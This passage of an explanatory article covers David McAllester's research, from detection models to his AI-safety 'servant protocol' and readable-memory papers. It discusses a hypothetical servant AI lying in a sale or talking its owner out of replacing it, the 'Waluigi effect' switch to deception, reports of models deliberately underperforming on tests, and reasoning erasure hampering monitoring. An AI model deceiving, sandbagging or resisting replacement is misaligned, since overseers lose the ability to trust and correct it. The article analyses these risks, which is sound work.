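In 1992, Ronald Williams published a method of this kind that learned slowly because it used the rewards the program actually received, which are noisy. The 1999 paper showed that a learned estimate of q could replace those rewards under certain conditions. It also proved that a method of this kind settles on a policy that no small change can improve.

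Developers now use descendants of these methods to train language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem ten times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Subtracting the average reward of 0.2 from each reward gives each right answer a weight of +0.8 and each wrong one −0.2. The update then makes the words in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. These descendants differ in how they limit the size of each update, but as Zhu and colleagues note, they all aim to maximize expected reward.

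How much of this depends on the 1999 theorem is debatable. Williams's result is enough when only the finished answer gets a reward. The theorem matters more for methods that also learn to estimate future reward, such as PPO, which OpenAI used to train the original ChatGPT.

### The deformable part model

McAllester published the deformable part model, the detector behind his vision awards, with Pedro Felzenszwalb and Deva Ramanan in 2008. It represents an object as a coarse template for the whole, plus finer templates for parts that can move a little. The templates match patterns of edges rather than colours. In a picture of a person, the coarse template might match the upright outline while the finer ones match the head and feet.

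The detector slides the whole template over the image at many sizes. At each position it looks for the best place for each part, and computes

score = match of the whole + Σ (match of each part − cost of its displacement).

The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the part's usual place, so it is small for a slightly bent knee and large for a foot beside the head. A fast algorithm finds the best placement of a part for every position of the whole template at once.

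Training was harder because people had drawn boxes around the objects in the training photographs but had not marked their parts, so the program had to find the parts itself. It used its current templates to estimate where the parts were, adjusted the templates to separate objects from background, and then repeated both steps. To save time, it concentrated on the pieces of background that it was most likely to mistake for an object.

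The 2008 detector scored twice as high at finding people in the PASCAL VOC photographs as the best entry in the 2006 contest. It also beat the best 2007 results in ten of the twenty categories. Ross Girshick, then a student, joined the team for a stronger version. It used several models per category, so bicycles seen from the front and from the side could have separate models.

Girshick then led the work that replaced the deformable part model. In 2014, at Berkeley, he and three colleagues introduced R-CNN, which picks out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object and runs a neural network on each. The network had first learned to classify a much larger collection of photographs, so it could use learned features instead of hand-designed edge patterns. On the 2007 PASCAL VOC test, R-CNN scored 58.5% in mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects without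 false alarms, compared with 33.7% for the last major version of the deformable part model. A year later Girshick and colleagues showed that the older detector could be rewritten as a neural network in which one layer searches for the best place for each part.

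## What has he said about the risks of advanced AI?

McAllester has said since at least 2009 that machines will eventually improve themselves, and has called this prospect dangerous. His main safety proposal is a law allowing advanced AI only as a personal servant that carries out one person's requests and obeys the law.

### The 2009 panel

In 2008 the president of AAAI, the scientific society that had made McAllester a fellow, set up a panel of 25 researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI, McAllester chaired one of its three groups, "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines". Nineteen panel members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

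That August, the panel's chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It described overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The group also saw value in research on how to predict and check the behaviour of complex systems.

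McAllester himself was less comfortable. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him in Computational Complexity (2009), a few weeks before the report came out. McAllester would not commit to a date for computers to outthink people, but he said it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people can easily converse with computers, and he thought people would notice it when automated help systems became actually helpful. People can now converse easily with computers, well within the couple of decades he mentioned. The second was the "AI chain reaction", when a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same.

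A reader of the interim report later emailed McAllester to ask what had happened to the plan to explain the scientists' comfort. In a reply that he let the reader publish, McAllester wrote that many people had supported that wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of a chain reaction in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

So the report is a poor guide to what the chairman of that group believed. The last remark is also strange coming from him, since he called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario", according to the *Pittsburgh Tribune-Review*. Part of the explanation, judging by his blog, is that he expected the danger to come late.

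### The blog and the 2023 statement

McAllester started his blog, "Machine Thoughts", in 2013. Langford (2013) announced it that July in a one-line post, *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later, Scott Alexander quoted the blog in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. Alexander was responding to press articles which claimed that the people building AI did not worry about it, and he listed McAllester among the prominent researchers who did.

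McAllester complained that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He thought it more rational to admit that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, had told him it would take between five and five hundred years. Because that range was so wide, McAllester thought it prudent to start thinking about "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people.

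He also expected the early stages of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) to be safe, because the systems would not be too intelligent. He thought researchers would have time during that period to test ideas such as his "servant mission" and to think about the more dangerous systems to come.

This plan is sensible if the safe period lasts long enough and its lessons carry over to stronger systems, but both are doubtful. A chain reaction of the kind he described to Fortnow could make the period short, and a weak system may behave well only because it cannot do much harm.

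In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At least four other members of the 2009 panel signed it too, including both chairs. The signatures do not contradict the interim report, since people can think a disaster unlikely and still want to prevent it, but signing the statement was a big change from wanting to reassure the public.

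### Why he expects AI with lasting goals

McAllester gave a full version of his argument in autumn 2024, in *AI Safety*, a lecture for his deep learning course at TTIC. It starts from how language models worked at the time. If a user asks for a Python script that sorts strings alphabetically, the model writes the script and waits for the next request. McAllester called the goal of fulfilling such a request "ephemeral", and he described a model with only ephemeral goals as a servant without goals of its own.

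McAllester called an AI "agentive" if it has persistent goals, meaning goals it pursues consistently through several rounds of interaction with others. His example is negotiating a contract, where each side has to keep pursuing what it wants as offers go back and forth. Such an AI could go rogue, either by pursuing an unintended interpretation of its goal or by doing harm because the goal was too narrow.

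McAllester considered agentive AI inevitable because people will gain from using it. He argued that once AI is competent enough, a company will make more profit with an AI in charge, an army will fight better under AI generals, and a political campaign will do better with an AI manager. This argument shows that the incentive will be strong, but not that agentive AI is inevitable, since laws sometimes stop people from doing profitable things. His own solution depends on this, because it is a law.

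Somebody then has to give the AI its goal. McAllester compared this to hiring a lawyer, who is on your side but earns more if the case drags on. He contrasted two views of the difficulty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine's goals never cover everything people care about, so it may do things that seem stupid to us. The psychologist Steven Pinker replies that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what people meant.

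McAllester saw no alternative to stating goals in ordinary language, as people do in laws and treaties, and leaving the machine to interpret them. Anthropic had tried this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges actions against written principles. McAllester called the interpretation of such goals a deep problem, and Pinker's reply addresses only part of it. McAllester accepted that facts do not determine goals, and what people meant by a request is also a fact, so a machine could understand the request perfectly and still pursue a different goal that its training had rewarded.

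### The servant protocol

Under McAllester's servant protocol, the law would limit AGI to personal servants. Each servant's one fundamental goal is to fulfil its master's requests within the law. The master is legally responsible for what the servant does. The servant is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or enter into contracts. The master can read its thoughts, and its makers must design its goals so that it does not object to this.

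McAllester thought this clearer than Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. Society could control all the servants at once by changing the law. People and countries would go on negotiating as they do now, with better help. Because everyone would have a servant, the servants would oppose each other whenever their masters did, which would limit any one person's power.

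He had presented the idea a year earlier in a talk, *I. The MathZero Project II. AI Safety, AI Architectures, and AI Consciousness*. He called the servants "advobots" then, and he wanted to build the mission permanently into the machine's processor. He also offered a possible legal definition of AGI. A system would qualify if it matched a normal person at a list of abilities, including conversation, foreseeing the consequences of actions, understanding what others think, and remembering its own thoughts. Any system that qualified would also be legally conscious, which fits poorly with the 2024 rule that a servant can never be a person. In both talks he suggested that lawmakers could instead leave the term undefined and let the courts work out its meaning, as they have with "intent" and "assault".

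Suppose Ana asks her servant to sell her van for at least $9,000, and Ben asks his to buy it for at most $10,000. The servants trade offers and settle on $9,400. Neither servant can enter into a contract, so Ana and Ben sign the contract themselves. So far the protocol works well, because each servant has a clear goal and both Ana and Ben can be held to the deal.

If Ana's servant has read a garage report that says the brakes are worn, and Ana has forgotten about it, her request gives the servant a reason to keep quiet. Only the law might stop it, and in many places the law lets a private seller stay silent about a fault but not lie about it. If Ben's servant asks about the brakes and Ana's servant lies, Ana is responsible for a lie she did not ask for or know about. She could have read her servant's thoughts, but a servant saves her little time if she has to read everything it thinks. The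 protocol gives Ben no right to read them. Making Ana responsible gives her a reason to choose an honest servant, but this helps only if she can tell which ones are honest.

The price also depends on how good the servants are. If Ben can afford a better servant, he will get better terms in this bargain and most others. Allowing one servant per person limits individual power only if the servants are about equally capable, and the protocol has no rule to ensure that.

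### His own objections

McAllester wanted one team to design a safety system and another to look for its weaknesses, and he looked for some of them himself. In 2024 he worried most about instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal, such as staying in operation, having money and power, and winning friends. He cited Russell's example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. He answered that a servant's instrumental goals are also its master's, so it seems right for the two to coincide.

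In the van sale they coincide, since any money the servant gets is Ana's. They differ if Ana wants to call off the sale or replace the servant, because a servant set on completing the sale has a reason to talk her out of either. The protocol requires the servant to fulfil the requests she expresses, but has no rule about how far it may influence those requests.

In the 2023 talk he raised a different problem, particular to language models. They learn by imitating people, who do not have clear objectives and do not always follow instructions. A model's helpful remarks fit a helpful character and a deceptive one pretending to be helpful equally well, so they never rule out the deceptive character. A single openly deceptive remark, however, rules out the helpful one. The model can therefore switch to deception at any turn of the conversation, and once it has switched it tends to stay that way.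 This is called the "Waluigi effect", after Luigi's evil twin in the Mario games.

### Agents since 2024

McAllester said in the 2024 lecture that current models were safe and not agentive, and that their designs seemed unlikely to be adequate for AGI. His claim about agency was out of date by late 2026, when models were working as agents, alone or in teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such an agent can keep to its goal through many rounds of interaction, which fits his definition of agentive, even if the goal came from one instruction and ends with the job. His distinction between ephemeral and persistent goals worked best when a model finished its task in a single reply. But he was right that people would build agents because they are useful.

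Researchers have also found that models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests without saying so. This looks a lot like McAllester's problem with the lawyer, though it does not prove that the models have lasting aims of their own.

### Readable memory

McAllester's hope of reading an AI's thoughts depends on changing how language models store knowledge. They keep much of it in their parameters, which are hard to interpret and go out of date, for example when a country elects a new president. He proposed moving facts into an external memory. The model would work like a computer's processor, loading items from memory into its context (the text it can consider at one time) and writing new items back. It could read today's newspaper and remember it. If the entries were in plain English, people could see what the model looked up and wrote down, and correct its false beliefs. He told his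 students that TTIC would try research in this direction, and in 2025 he co-wrote three papers on parts of the idea.

The entries in a retrieval database are usually blocks of raw text cut from documents. *Context-Efficient Retrieval with Factual Decomposition* (Li, McAllester and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to guess what questions people might ask about a passage, then break the passage into short labelled facts that would help answer them, such as "Alan Turing's year of birth: 1912". It repeats this several times and pools the results, because each run picks out different facts.

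They tested the method on questions about stories, research papers and long articles. For any given amount of retrieved text, it led to better answers than raw blocks or summaries did, especially when the amount was small. Three reviewers checked 200 facts from each collection and found no significant problems. The memory's accuracy still depends on the model that writes it, though, so if the model misreads a passage, the memory will contain a false statement that is clearly written.

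It is often hard to tell whether a model looked up an answer or already knew it. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with questions about the previous day's news. Its program collects articles from 29 sources, then one AI agent writes multiple-choice questions and another discards the unclear ones. A set of 2,350 questions from March 2025 cost about $4 to make. Human checkers judged 92% of one sample to be clear and found no wrong answers in another.

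Models did much worse on this fresh news without help. Letting them search recent articles narrowed the gap between small and large models, which supports McAllester's view that a model with a good memory can store fewer facts itself. He had also suggested that such a model might need much less training data, but neither team trained one to test this.

The third paper, *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025), describes a way for models to discard reasoning they no longer need. A model that reasons step by step normally keeps every step in its context, so a long search can fill the context. *PENCIL* trains models to put markers around each piece of working and its result. Once the result is complete, the program deletes the working and keeps only the result. In a SAT problem, for instance, the model supposes that p is true, follows the consequences and reaches a contradiction. It then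 keeps only the finding that this branch failed, and tries p as false.

On a harder relative of SAT with ten variables, erasing cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 649. On SAT problems with ten variables, the model with erasing got all 100 test cases right, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning did no better than chance within the same limit of 2,048 tokens. On Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues which of five neighbours owns the fish, a model with only 25 million parameters scored 97% with erasing and 25% without. But these models were specialists trained on the worked solutions of known algorithms, so the results give little evidence about whether a general model could learn what is safe to forget.

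Yang and colleagues also proved that, for any computation that needs T steps and S units of memory, some fixed transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can carry it out with erasing. The transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to T, and its context never grows beyond a fixed multiple of S. Without erasing, the context has to grow in proportion to T, which is usually much larger than S. The model erases by replacing its text with a summary. Doing this after every step would take up most of its time, so it does so only when the text is more than twice as long as the summary would be.

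Erasing complicates safety, because anyone who wants to follow the machine's thoughts has to keep a separate copy of what it deletes. All three papers measured performance, and none tested whether a readable memory makes an AI safer. McAllester did suggest a testable condition, that the machine should draw the same conclusions from an entry as a person who reads it. If Ana's servant has "the brakes are worn" in its memory, it should conclude that the van needs repair. If the words meant something else to the servant, reading its memory would mislead her.
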